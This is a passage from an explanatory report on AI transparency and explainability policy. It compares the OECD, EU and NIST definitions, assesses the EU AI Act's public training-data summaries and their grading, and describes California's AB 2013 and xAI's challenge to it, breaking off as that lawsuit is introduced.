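# Transparency and explainability of AI training and outputs as a policy goal

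## What transparency and explainability mean, and why governments want them

Transparency and explainability are two goals that governments and international bodies set for artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency means that accurate information about how a developer built, trained and tested an AI system, and how people use it, is available to a stated audience. Explainability means being able to give reasons for a particular output, such as a refused loan or a chatbot's answer, in terms its recipient can understand. Since 2019 both goals have appeared, usually together, in intergovernmental recommendations, ethics guidelines, technical standards and the European Union's AI Act, but a developer can meet one without meeting the other. A notice that AI was used, such as a label on a chatbot, is separate from both because people learn from it only that they are dealing with a machine.

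### From training to output

An AI model is a calculation that turns an input into an output. The numbers that fix the calculation, called weights, are set by training rather than by hand. A bank, for example, might want to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. Its engineers gather training data, the examples from which the model's behaviour comes, such as 200,000 past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts, payment history and whether they repaid. The engineers start with arbitrary weights, run the calculation on some of the past borrowers and measure how far the predictions are from what happened. A standard procedure then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. After many rounds the error stops falling and the engineers freeze the weights.

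From then on, the computer runs the calculation once on each new applicant's figures and produces a probability of default. The bank chooses a cut-off and refuses applicants above it. The 200,000 old loans affect the result only through the weights they helped set.

If the calculation is short, a person can follow all of it. Suppose the model computes a score from three facts:

z = −3 + 3 × (debts as a share of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

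and converts it to a probability of default with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant whose debts equal half her income, with two missed payments and one year in her job, gets z = −3 + 1.5 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 0, which makes p 50%. If the bank's cut-off is 20%, it refuses her. Without the missed payments z would be −1.6 and p about 17%, and she would get the loan. So the missed payments decided it, and anyone with a pocket calculator can check. A model like this, simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation directly, is an interpretable model.

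The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which EU law calls general-purpose AI models, are far more complex. They are neural networks, made up of many layers of weighted sums. Each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input, with a small non-linear step in between. For text, the input is the conversation so far, cut into fragments of words, and the output is a probability for every fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training follows the same logic as at the bank, except that the error is how badly the network predicted the next fragment in an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training push the network towards answers its developer prefers.

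If the developer publishes all of the model's billions of weights, a reader with enough hardware can rerun the calculation and inspect each multiplication. But the weights aren't labeled, and none of them stands for "missed payments". A single weight typically contributes to many unrelated answers, and its effect on any one of them depends on the input and the other weights. So the reader can have a complete and accurate record of the arithmetic behind an answer without knowing the reason for it.

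Published weights are still useful because outside researchers can vary the input and observe the output, or look for structure inside the network. Looking for this structure is part of interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks too complex to follow directly. This work is slow, and a person who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer will usually get a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. The explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, but it may only sound plausible, and the recipient often cannot tell the difference.

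### One loan model, four cells

Training and output are therefore separate things to be open about, and separate things to give reasons for. For the bank's model the combinations look like this:

| | Transparent: information is available | Explainable: someone can give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The bank publishes where the 200,000 loan records came from, which years they cover, what it left out and how often the model erred in tests. | The bank can say why the model counts a short time in a job as a risk: in the old records, recent hires defaulted more often, many of them in a single recession year. |
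| **Output** | The applicant sees the data the bank used about her, her 50% score, the 20% cut-off and whether a person reviewed the case. | The applicant learns that two missed payments put her over the cut-off and that without them she would have got the loan. |

A bank can fill any one of these cells and leave the others empty. It could publish its records and weights without giving refused applicants any reasons, or give each applicant a careful reason while keeping the training data secret. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, similarly treats telling users that they face an AI system, showing auditors how it reaches outputs and opening up its training data as things an organisation can do separately and by different means.

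Disclosing information about a system does not make it understandable, in the sense that a given person can follow how it works. The bank might release an accurate data dictionary of several hundred pages without helping the applicant understand the system. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, calls transparency "performative" when developers disclose information that people outside the technical professions struggle to interpret.

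Conversely, a single decision can be explained while the system stays opaque. If the bank replaced its three-input formula with a large neural network, it might still establish that the missed payments decided the outcome of this application. But neither the bank nor the applicant could infer from that how the network would treat a self-employed person with no debts, or whether it treats one neighbourhood worse than another.

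### How official texts draw the line

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, revised the text in 2024. It is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment. Under Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", those who build or run AI systems should provide meaningful information so that people understand in general what these systems can and cannot do, know when they are dealing with one, can understand outputs that affect them, and can challenge outputs that harm them. To help people understand an output, the information should cover the data, factors, processes or logic behind it in plain language, "where feasible and useful". This qualifier matters because the developer of a large language model could argue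 in good faith that no such account is feasible.

The principle contains no line between its two title words. The OECD draws one in a commentary, the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. Transparency there covers notice that AI is in use, and also the means for people to understand how others develop, train, operate and deploy a system. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The OECD adds that transparency does not in general extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be trade secrets and partly because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. The argument from complexity is sound for the refused applicant, and the arithmetic of weights shows why. It is much weaker for an auditor, who may want exactly those records. (The European Union and California have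 since passed laws that require developers to describe their training data, though not to hand it over.)

In the same commentary, the OECD warns that making a system explainable may require engineers to cut its variables to a number people can understand, which can make it less accurate. It adds that the expense may fall hardest on small firms, but gives no measurements for either claim.

A group of experts advising the European Commission sorted the material differently. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the group presented a month before the OECD adopted its text, transparency is one of seven requirements, and explainability is one of the three parts of transparency. PANELFIT, a European research project on the ethics and law of information technology, reproduces the wording:

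- Traceability means documenting the datasets, the gathering and labelling of data, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that people can find out why a decision was wrong and avoid repeating it.
- Explainability covers the technical process and also the human decisions around it, such as why an organisation deployed the system at all. Where a system significantly affects someone's life, that person should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to a layperson, a regulator or a researcher, as the case may be.
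- Communication means that AI systems must not pass themselves off as human, and that users should hear about their capabilities and limits.

Traceability mostly corresponds to the training row of the grid, but it also covers the logging of decisions. The OECD includes traceability too, but since the 2024 revision has placed it under a separate principle on accountability. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps the experts' arrangement. *Transparency Obligations*, an unofficial guide to the Act, quotes its Recital 27, which defines transparency as including traceability, explainability and notice.

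A third scheme comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, which released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, *AI RMF 1.0*, in January 2023. Under this framework, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. For the refused applicant, the "what" is that a model built on certain records scored her at 50% on a certain day. The "how" is the calculation in which her missed payments raised the score. The "why" is that the score means about half of such borrowers default, by the model's estimate, and the bank will not lend at those odds.

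NIST divides what the OECD calls explainability into two concepts. It also defines transparency broadly, to cover everything from design decisions and training data to who deployed the system and when. It recommends support for tracing a system's decisions back to subsets of its training data, which belongs in the top right cell of the grid and which few other official texts address. Computer scientists use some of these terms differently, however. They call a model interpretable if a person can follow it from end to end, which is closer to what NIST means by explainable.

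NIST's own definitions have changed. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk fifteen months earlier, NIST (2021) had defined all three words by how people perceive a system. A system was transparent if its output gave people enough information to evaluate compliance, explainable if they could easily understand how the model operated, and interpretable if they could use the output to make a meaningful decision. The definitions may change again, since NIST has announced on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that it is revising version 1.0.

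Other bodies' definitions add to the confusion. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, adopts the international standard definition of explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand. ITI's *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022) says explainability answers the question "why", the word NIST reserves for interpretability, but a few lines later says explainability is more about the "how". It also uses "disclosure" for what most people would call notice. *Transparency and Explainability*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes in transparency the ability to know how and why a model performed as it did in a specific context, which the OECD would call explainability. The final draft of *Information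 technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, defines transparency as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system.

These differences matter to anyone who has to comply. A supplier that gives its customers full documentation but cannot explain any individual output could reasonably claim to be transparent under the ISO/IEC definition, but would not meet the Turing Institute's.

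Genovesi and colleagues rated seven documents, including the AI Act, the EU experts' guidelines and an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, against 24 criteria, such as whether the document ties transparency to training data or to particular outputs. At least two researchers assessed each document, and a larger group settled disagreements. They found no two documents with fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All but one connected it with explaining outputs, and code, models and training data came up consistently, but many did not treat disclosure of weights as an obligation. The researchers attribute the differences partly to drafting, because the documents mostly list measures and leave the reader to infer the concept. The sample was small and came out of discussions on German standardisation, and most of the documents predate the spread of large language models. A wider sample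 would probably not show more agreement.

### Four reasons and the audience for each

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules around the world, governments share two worries in particular: AI systems increasingly imitate human conversation, and people who deal with these systems cannot see the factors behind the systems' decisions. There are four reasons to address these worries, and each implies a different audience.

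Trust is the reason officials give most readily. The preamble to the OECD's recommendation calls the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their adoption, and NIST stated in 2023 that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding. The audience is the general public, which needs a short, readable account of what a system does and how often it fails. But more confidence is only a gain if the system deserves it. Governments should want warranted trust, which rises and falls with how reliable a system is for the task at hand. Even ITI, whose members want their products trusted, concedes that explanations can create misplaced confidence. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard for NIST, is more careful than the agency's earlier statement. It treats transparency as an intermediate effect, after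 which consumer trust may be very high, very low or anywhere in between.

*‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, from AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, makes the more basic objection that trusting someone means relying on them without checking, so people who already trust AI are unlikely to look for documentation. This seems right about most individuals. A few specialists could still read the documents while everyone else trusts the specialists, but then the documents would need to be written for specialists instead of the public. Whether explanations improve trust in practice has to be tested by experiment.

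Letting people contest decisions requires informing a much narrower audience, the people affected by them, who may never have used the system. The refused applicant needs the reasons for her own refusal and the data about her, early enough to act on them. If one of the two missed payments belongs to somebody with a similar name, she can have the record corrected. Knowing where the 200,000 training loans came from is of little help with that, but it becomes useful if she suspects discrimination. She or her lawyer would then need figures on the model's training and its other outputs, because one file cannot show a pattern across thousands of applicants. A right to an individual explanation therefore helps people challenge mistakes in their own cases but is poorly suited to addressing unfairness across a whole system.

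Holding developers to account requires information that someone can check against what the developers say, which is why NIST writes that accountability "presupposes transparency". The natural readers of this information are regulators, courts, independent auditors, journalists and the owners of copyright in training data. Official texts give them less attention than end users. All seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared mention end users, but only four explicitly name testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only the AI Act and one German specification deal specifically with regulators and public authorities.

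ITI objects to one form of this demand, the compulsory disclosure of source code. It argues that disclosure would endanger trade secrets and could help people manipulate a system, and that the code would not show how the system reached a decision. ITI has an obvious interest in opposing disclosure, but it is right about the last point. The risk to trade secrets is a stronger argument against publishing code than against inspecting it, since a regulator can read code in confidence. ITI also wanted the duties to fall on the company that deploys a system, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. The EU adopted this position only in part. Under the AI Act, as Genovesi and colleagues note, the developer of a general-purpose model must give information to the companies that build on it.

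Finally, governments want transparency for safety, which mostly involves sharing information among professionals. NIST points out that engineers can debug and monitor an explainable system more easily. Accident investigators need the records that the EU experts group under traceability, and companies need to know a system's limits before they rely on it. *Recital 72* of the EU AI Act says that developers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. According to NIST, a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but it is hard to find out whether an opaque one is. Wide publication can also make systems less safe. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that the evaluation results that help a customer judge whether a model suits a task can also be useful to malicious actors. A developer can give a government tester a list of a model's known weaknesses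 in confidence, but posting the list online gives it to attackers too.

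## The European Union's public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By contrast, much of the other information that developers must prepare under the Act goes to regulators and business customers in confidence. Developers who release their models under open-source licences are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but they must still publish the summary.

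The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". Its preamble (Recital 107) adds only that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and respect trade secrets. These aims conflict. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books needs to know which books it used, or at least which collections. The developer may want to withhold this information because it sees its choice of sources as an advantage over competitors, or because the novelist could use it as evidence in a lawsuit.

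The compromise is the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a form with instructions that officials wrote after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The summaries are meant to serve copyright holders, as well as people whose personal data may be in the training data, researchers, customers who wonder whether a developer trains on their data, and companies that build on a model and want to know how diverse its data is. The form covers every stage of training, from the first pass over web text to the later rounds that shape a model's answers, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering.

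The duty applies to every model released on or after 2 August 2025. Developers of models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they disclose and justify those gaps. Nobody could enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine. Until then, the Office supported developers and held what the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues". The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

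A developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

### What developers have to fill in

The form has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, ticks the types of data it used (text, images, audio, video) and gives the amount of each as a range. The ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens (word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The developer also describes the languages in the data and gives the date of the latest collection. It doesn't have to reveal how much of the data came from each source.

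The second part is about sources, and the Commission asks for more or less detail depending on how secret it thinks the source can reasonably be:

- Public datasets are collections that anyone can download for free. The developer names and links every "large" one, which means one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that went into training. A general description covers the rest.
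- For data licensed from copyright holders, the developer ticks yes or no and marks the types of data. The Commission's reasoning is that the copyright holders signed the contracts and therefore know.
- Other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, need names only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise the developer describes the content in general terms.
- For websites that the developer scraped itself, it names its crawler (the program that follows links and copies pages), gives the period of collection, and describes how the crawler treats paywalls and similar barriers. It then lists the domain names, such as example.com, in the top 10% by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
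- For user data, the developer ticks whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- Synthetic data is the output of other AI models. The developer names the models that produced it if they are on the market, and describes any others.
- A free-text field covers everything else, such as books the developer digitised and examples that people wrote for pay.

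The third part covers data processing. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works in bulk, but copyright holders can opt out of it. The developer describes how it identified and respected these opt-outs and what it did to keep illegal content out of the training data. The Commission expressly leaves out how developers select data to make a model more capable, which is probably the information they guard most closely.

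For most copyright holders the list of domains is the most valuable field, but it has two large gaps. A publisher whose site falls outside the top 10% can't learn from the list whether the site was scraped. The Commission recommends that developers answer when such a publisher asks them directly, but they don't have to. The list also covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a developer can name it and link to it without listing any websites. If the developer also states which release it used, a publisher can still look for her own pages in that release.

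### From five summaries to eighty

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and the French developer Mistral with its 3-series models in early December. None of the three companies published a completed template. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, reprints in full the passages on training data that the companies published instead. OpenAI's was a single sentence that listed the public internet, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers as sources.

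Warso and Keller suggested two explanations. The companies might be stalling, each waiting for another to go first while the AI Office could not yet impose fines. Or they might not want to admit that they all train on roughly the same data, which is all the public data they can get. In that case, their lists of domains would be nearly identical and would reveal no trade secrets.

Few summaries had been published by January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a search using search engines, chatbots, model pages, legal pages and technical reports. Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found summaries for four models: SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, a platform for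 sharing models; Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative; Bielik from SpeakLeash, an open Polish collaboration; and an image model from Bria AI. A fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the template but had a different title. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were working on understanding the requirements.

Two months later Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argued that if small teams could complete the form, well-funded companies could too. They are right that it can be done, but the small teams had less to disclose. The first Apertus summary, for example, had nothing to report under private datasets, crawling or user data. A company with licensing deals, its own crawler and hundreds of millions of users has to complete all of those sections, and its answers carry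 more legal risk.

What happened next fits the explanation that companies were delaying. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for an older model, is dated 30 July. By 7 August the researchers had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models should have had one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December the running table in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer in the August count, which has since expanded to include ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

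Both December figures need qualification. Of the 16 summaries that still awaited a grade, 12 were Microsoft's, several of them for early Phi models whose deadline is not until August 2027. The count of missing summaries depends on what counts as a separate model. The Commission allows one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical for each, and Google publishes one document for a whole family. The lab thinks Google's approach hides real differences between models, and 14 of the 46 summaries it lists as missing are Google's. It also lists summaries for two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but concedes that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate one for Sol if Sol is a version of Luna, which has one. The lab calls its list preliminary, and an official ruling could shorten it considerably.

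The summaries are also hard to find. There is no official register, and the lab's researchers came across some of them more or less by accident. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of from its model documentation. Maynard, who collected summaries for a personal website, found them in five different formats and had to extract the one for SmolLM3 from the source code of an app, where a copyright holder without technical help would probably not have found it.

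### How the grades work

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template down into 242 measures, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. An evaluator scores each one 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for its importance. Each measure belongs to one of six qualities. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers accessibility and comprehension, and should reflect whether somebody could act on the information. For each grade, the researchers average the scores within each of eight sections, average the sections, and convert the resulting percentage into a letter from A+ to F.

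They count optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteer more information. They exclude fields that don't apply, so a developer who truthfully ticks "no" for crawling isn't penalized. For the first five summaries, one person graded and another checked the grades, and they recorded no disagreements. This is weak evidence of reliability because the checker worked from the first person's scores.

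Apertus scored highest in January, with 93% for transparency (A) and 97% for usefulness (A+). Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% (D) and 25% (F). Microsoft had answered the form's question about training on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft had meant the document as its legally required summary.

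By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from four comparatively small developers: Pleias, OpenLLM France, Bria AI and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI had scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. All six of OpenAI's summaries and all eight of Anthropic's received a D+ for usefulness.

The gap between small and large developers is too wide and regular to be an artefact of the method, but individual grades deserve some caution. The Commission asks for very little about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trains only on such data, could get an A for usefulness in January without naming any photographer or agency. The grade shows how well a developer filled in the form, and a reader may still know little about the data. No one checks the answers against the data. As Maynard points out, if a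 developer ticks "no" for user data, the public has to rely on the developer's word.

A single tick can also change a grade substantially. When the Swiss team published a summary for its next model, Apertus v1.5, in July 2026, it ticked "yes" for crawlers and left the fields that follow blank. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the crawling section 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness, which lowered the summary's overall grades to C and C+. The section would have scored 100% if the team had ticked "no", as it had for the earlier model. The "yes" may have been a slip, since other organisations had compiled all the large datasets in the summary. By December the grades had risen to B+ and A+.

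### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra, field by field

Even with the blank fields, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus v1.5, is a good comparison for OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Apertus's makers also publish the training data itself. OpenAI's summary, which received grades of C+ and D+, dates from September 2026, after enforcement had begun, so OpenAI had had a year to study the template.

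| Field | Apertus v1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, with the figure of 17 trillion added | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | 18 datasets with names, links and licences: six each for text, audio and images | "text from Common Crawl", without the release |
| Licensed data | None | Neither yes nor no; "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives |
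| Other private datasets | None | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled websites | Yes; all other fields blank | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of website instead of domain names |
| User data | None | "No" for the model, "yes" for other products, including ChatGPT |
| Synthetic data | Yes; no models named | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models |
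| Opt-outs | Removes sites that had opted out by January 2025, including from older crawls back to 2013 | Crawler "designed to respect" sites' instructions to GPTBot |
| Illegal content | A toxicity filter, with a link to the data behind it | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers |

The row on public datasets matters most. A newspaper publisher who reads the Swiss summary can download FineWeb-2, a text collection it names, and search it for her paper's web address. If she finds articles she had opted out, she has grounds for complaint. She learns from OpenAI's summary that the company used Common Crawl, an archive that periodically adds new releases. She can establish that her articles were in the archive, but not that they were in the releases OpenAI used or that they passed its filters.

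OpenAI also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video but names none of them. This could follow the rules if no dataset passes the 3% threshold to count as "large", though OpenAI would then need at least 34 small image datasets, and as many each for audio and video. That is possible, but a more natural reading is that some names are missing.

In the field for domain names, OpenAI wrote that its most relevant sources include academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". The instructions for this field are to list the top 10% of domain names, with a downloadable file suggested, and it is hard to see how a description without a single name could satisfy them. OpenAI could argue that its description fits the Commission's explanatory notice, which describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form".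 As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had not found any developer that listed the websites it crawls.

Some of OpenAI's other answers are accurate but could mislead. It ticks "no" for training on users' conversations with the model, then ticks "yes" for its other products and explains that these include ChatGPT. This is probably because nobody had talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release, so conversations with older models count as data from another product. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't trained on ChatGPT conversations. The dates for crawling start in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so somebody else must have collected the earliest pages, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

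OpenAI's answers about crawlers and synthetic data, though, are better than the Swiss team's. OpenAI gives the name of its crawler, which website owners need in order to block it, and names three of the models that generated training data. The Swiss team only ticks "yes" for synthetic data. The lab still gave that section full marks in August, which looks like an oversight.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*, an evaluation of one of OpenAI's earlier summaries, gives the section on crawled data 73% for transparency and 24% for usefulness. The transparency score is fairly high because OpenAI had filled in most of the fields. The usefulness score is more relevant to copyright holders, since the transparency score can make the problem with crawled data look smaller than it is.

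Companies could justify leaving out the domain names as protecting trade secrets, but that reason is weak if Warso and Keller are right that the lists would hardly differ. Fear of litigation seems more likely. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a company that lists reddit.com among its top sources gives Reddit evidence to use in court. The lab found in August that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in any summary, which supports this explanation, though only circumstantially.

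*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that the EU's summaries, like the similar ones California requires, show what data a developer used but not why. This criticism would apply even if every developer matched Apertus. A crawler cannot fetch the whole web, so somebody decides which pages it visits first, and research on crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Somebody also decides which licensed data is good enough. Readers can't dispute these decisions because the summaries don't include them.

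The Commission deliberately left out data selection, which is a serious omission for researchers who study bias. It matters less to copyright holders, who mostly want to know whether their work is in the data. A list of domains would help them more than any explanation of why the data was chosen. A duty to publish reasons might also produce more of the tidy, after-the-fact accounts of improvised decisions that Orr criticises in existing documentation.

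### The AI Office's first requests

OpenAI says on its help pages that it publishes the summaries "in accordance with our obligations" under Article 53(1)(d). The lab disagrees, and wrote in August that most developers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of compliance. Only the AI Office can make the initial decision on whether the summaries comply, and it has begun to ask questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information"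 but were not that simple. Mätzler describes the AI Office's manner before August as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had written about copyright to developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered its informal questions. It had also sent separate questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name the developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

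A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and order a developer to take specific measures. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but not whether a particular book or article was in the training data. The novelist has to go to the developer, a mediator or a court for that. If her complaint is about the summary itself, she can use the AI Office's complaint tool.

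In early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab still described the investigation as under way, and no fine over a summary was publicly known. Judging by Virkkunen's account, the AI Office began with developers that had not published a summary or had not replied to the office. It has not publicly decided whether developers that did publish one can describe kinds of websites instead of naming them in the space the form provides.

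## California's training data law and the xAI lawsuit

California created a similar duty in September 2024 with Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), now section 3111 of the California Civil Code. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the EU could enforce its own. Before making a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) available to Californians, its developer must post documentation about the training data on the developer's website, even if the system is free. The duty covers systems released since January 2022.

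The law covers many small companies. Under section 3110 of the California Civil Code, an update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system does. This includes the results of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on extra data. So a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model and offers it to the public probably has to publish too. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies, but it has no exemption for trade secrets.

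The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics:

- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected.
- Rights: whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, any personal information, or any aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers without their names).
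- Content: the number of data points, which can be a range, the types of data, and whether the developer used synthetic data.
- Use: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and when it first used them.

California has no template like the EU's, and its law doesn't require a list of websites or define "high-level summary". In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an early version of the bill had required "a description" of the datasets. Legislators weakened this requirement after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility.

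AB 2013 also doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. The state's attorney general would probably have to use California's general Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, and they can't collect penalties. An illustrator who objects to the use of her drawings as training data would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

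### What an illustrator can learn

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video, including data that "may be protected by copyright". OpenAI started collecting data around 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. But the crawled pages in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra go back to 2013, and the California law requires developers to disclose the collection period even when someone else collected the data.

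Anthropic answers topic by topic and at greater length. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compares the two companies' statements and finds that neither names a specific dataset. Johnston is more critical in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, whose title refers to a detection program's verdict on the document. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's figure is probably too low by a factor of thousands. For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation, but Johnston found no collection dates in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7.

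The largest omission from Anthropic's California statement concerns books. Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data, and litigation revealed that it had downloaded pirated books. It had also set out to buy and scan printed ones. The statement mentions neither practice, though a separate Anthropic notice about model training lists "physical texts" among the material the company may obtain. Johnston still thinks the statement may be the best of its kind.

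xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, published a statement as well, even though it was suing to block the law. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, it names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether any of these companies trained on her drawings. OpenAI's statement tells her only what she could have guessed, which is that the data includes images, some of it may be under copyright, and collection continues. xAI's EU summary is more helpful. In it, xAI reports that Grok 4.5 trained on more than a billion images, including "certain visual art works" and images from the social network X. If she posted her drawings on X, she has reason to suspect that xAI used them, but she still doesn't know.

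### xAI's three claims

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect (Goodwin, 2026). It asked a federal court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar the attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing it. In January it requested a preliminary injunction, which would have protected it from enforcement while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

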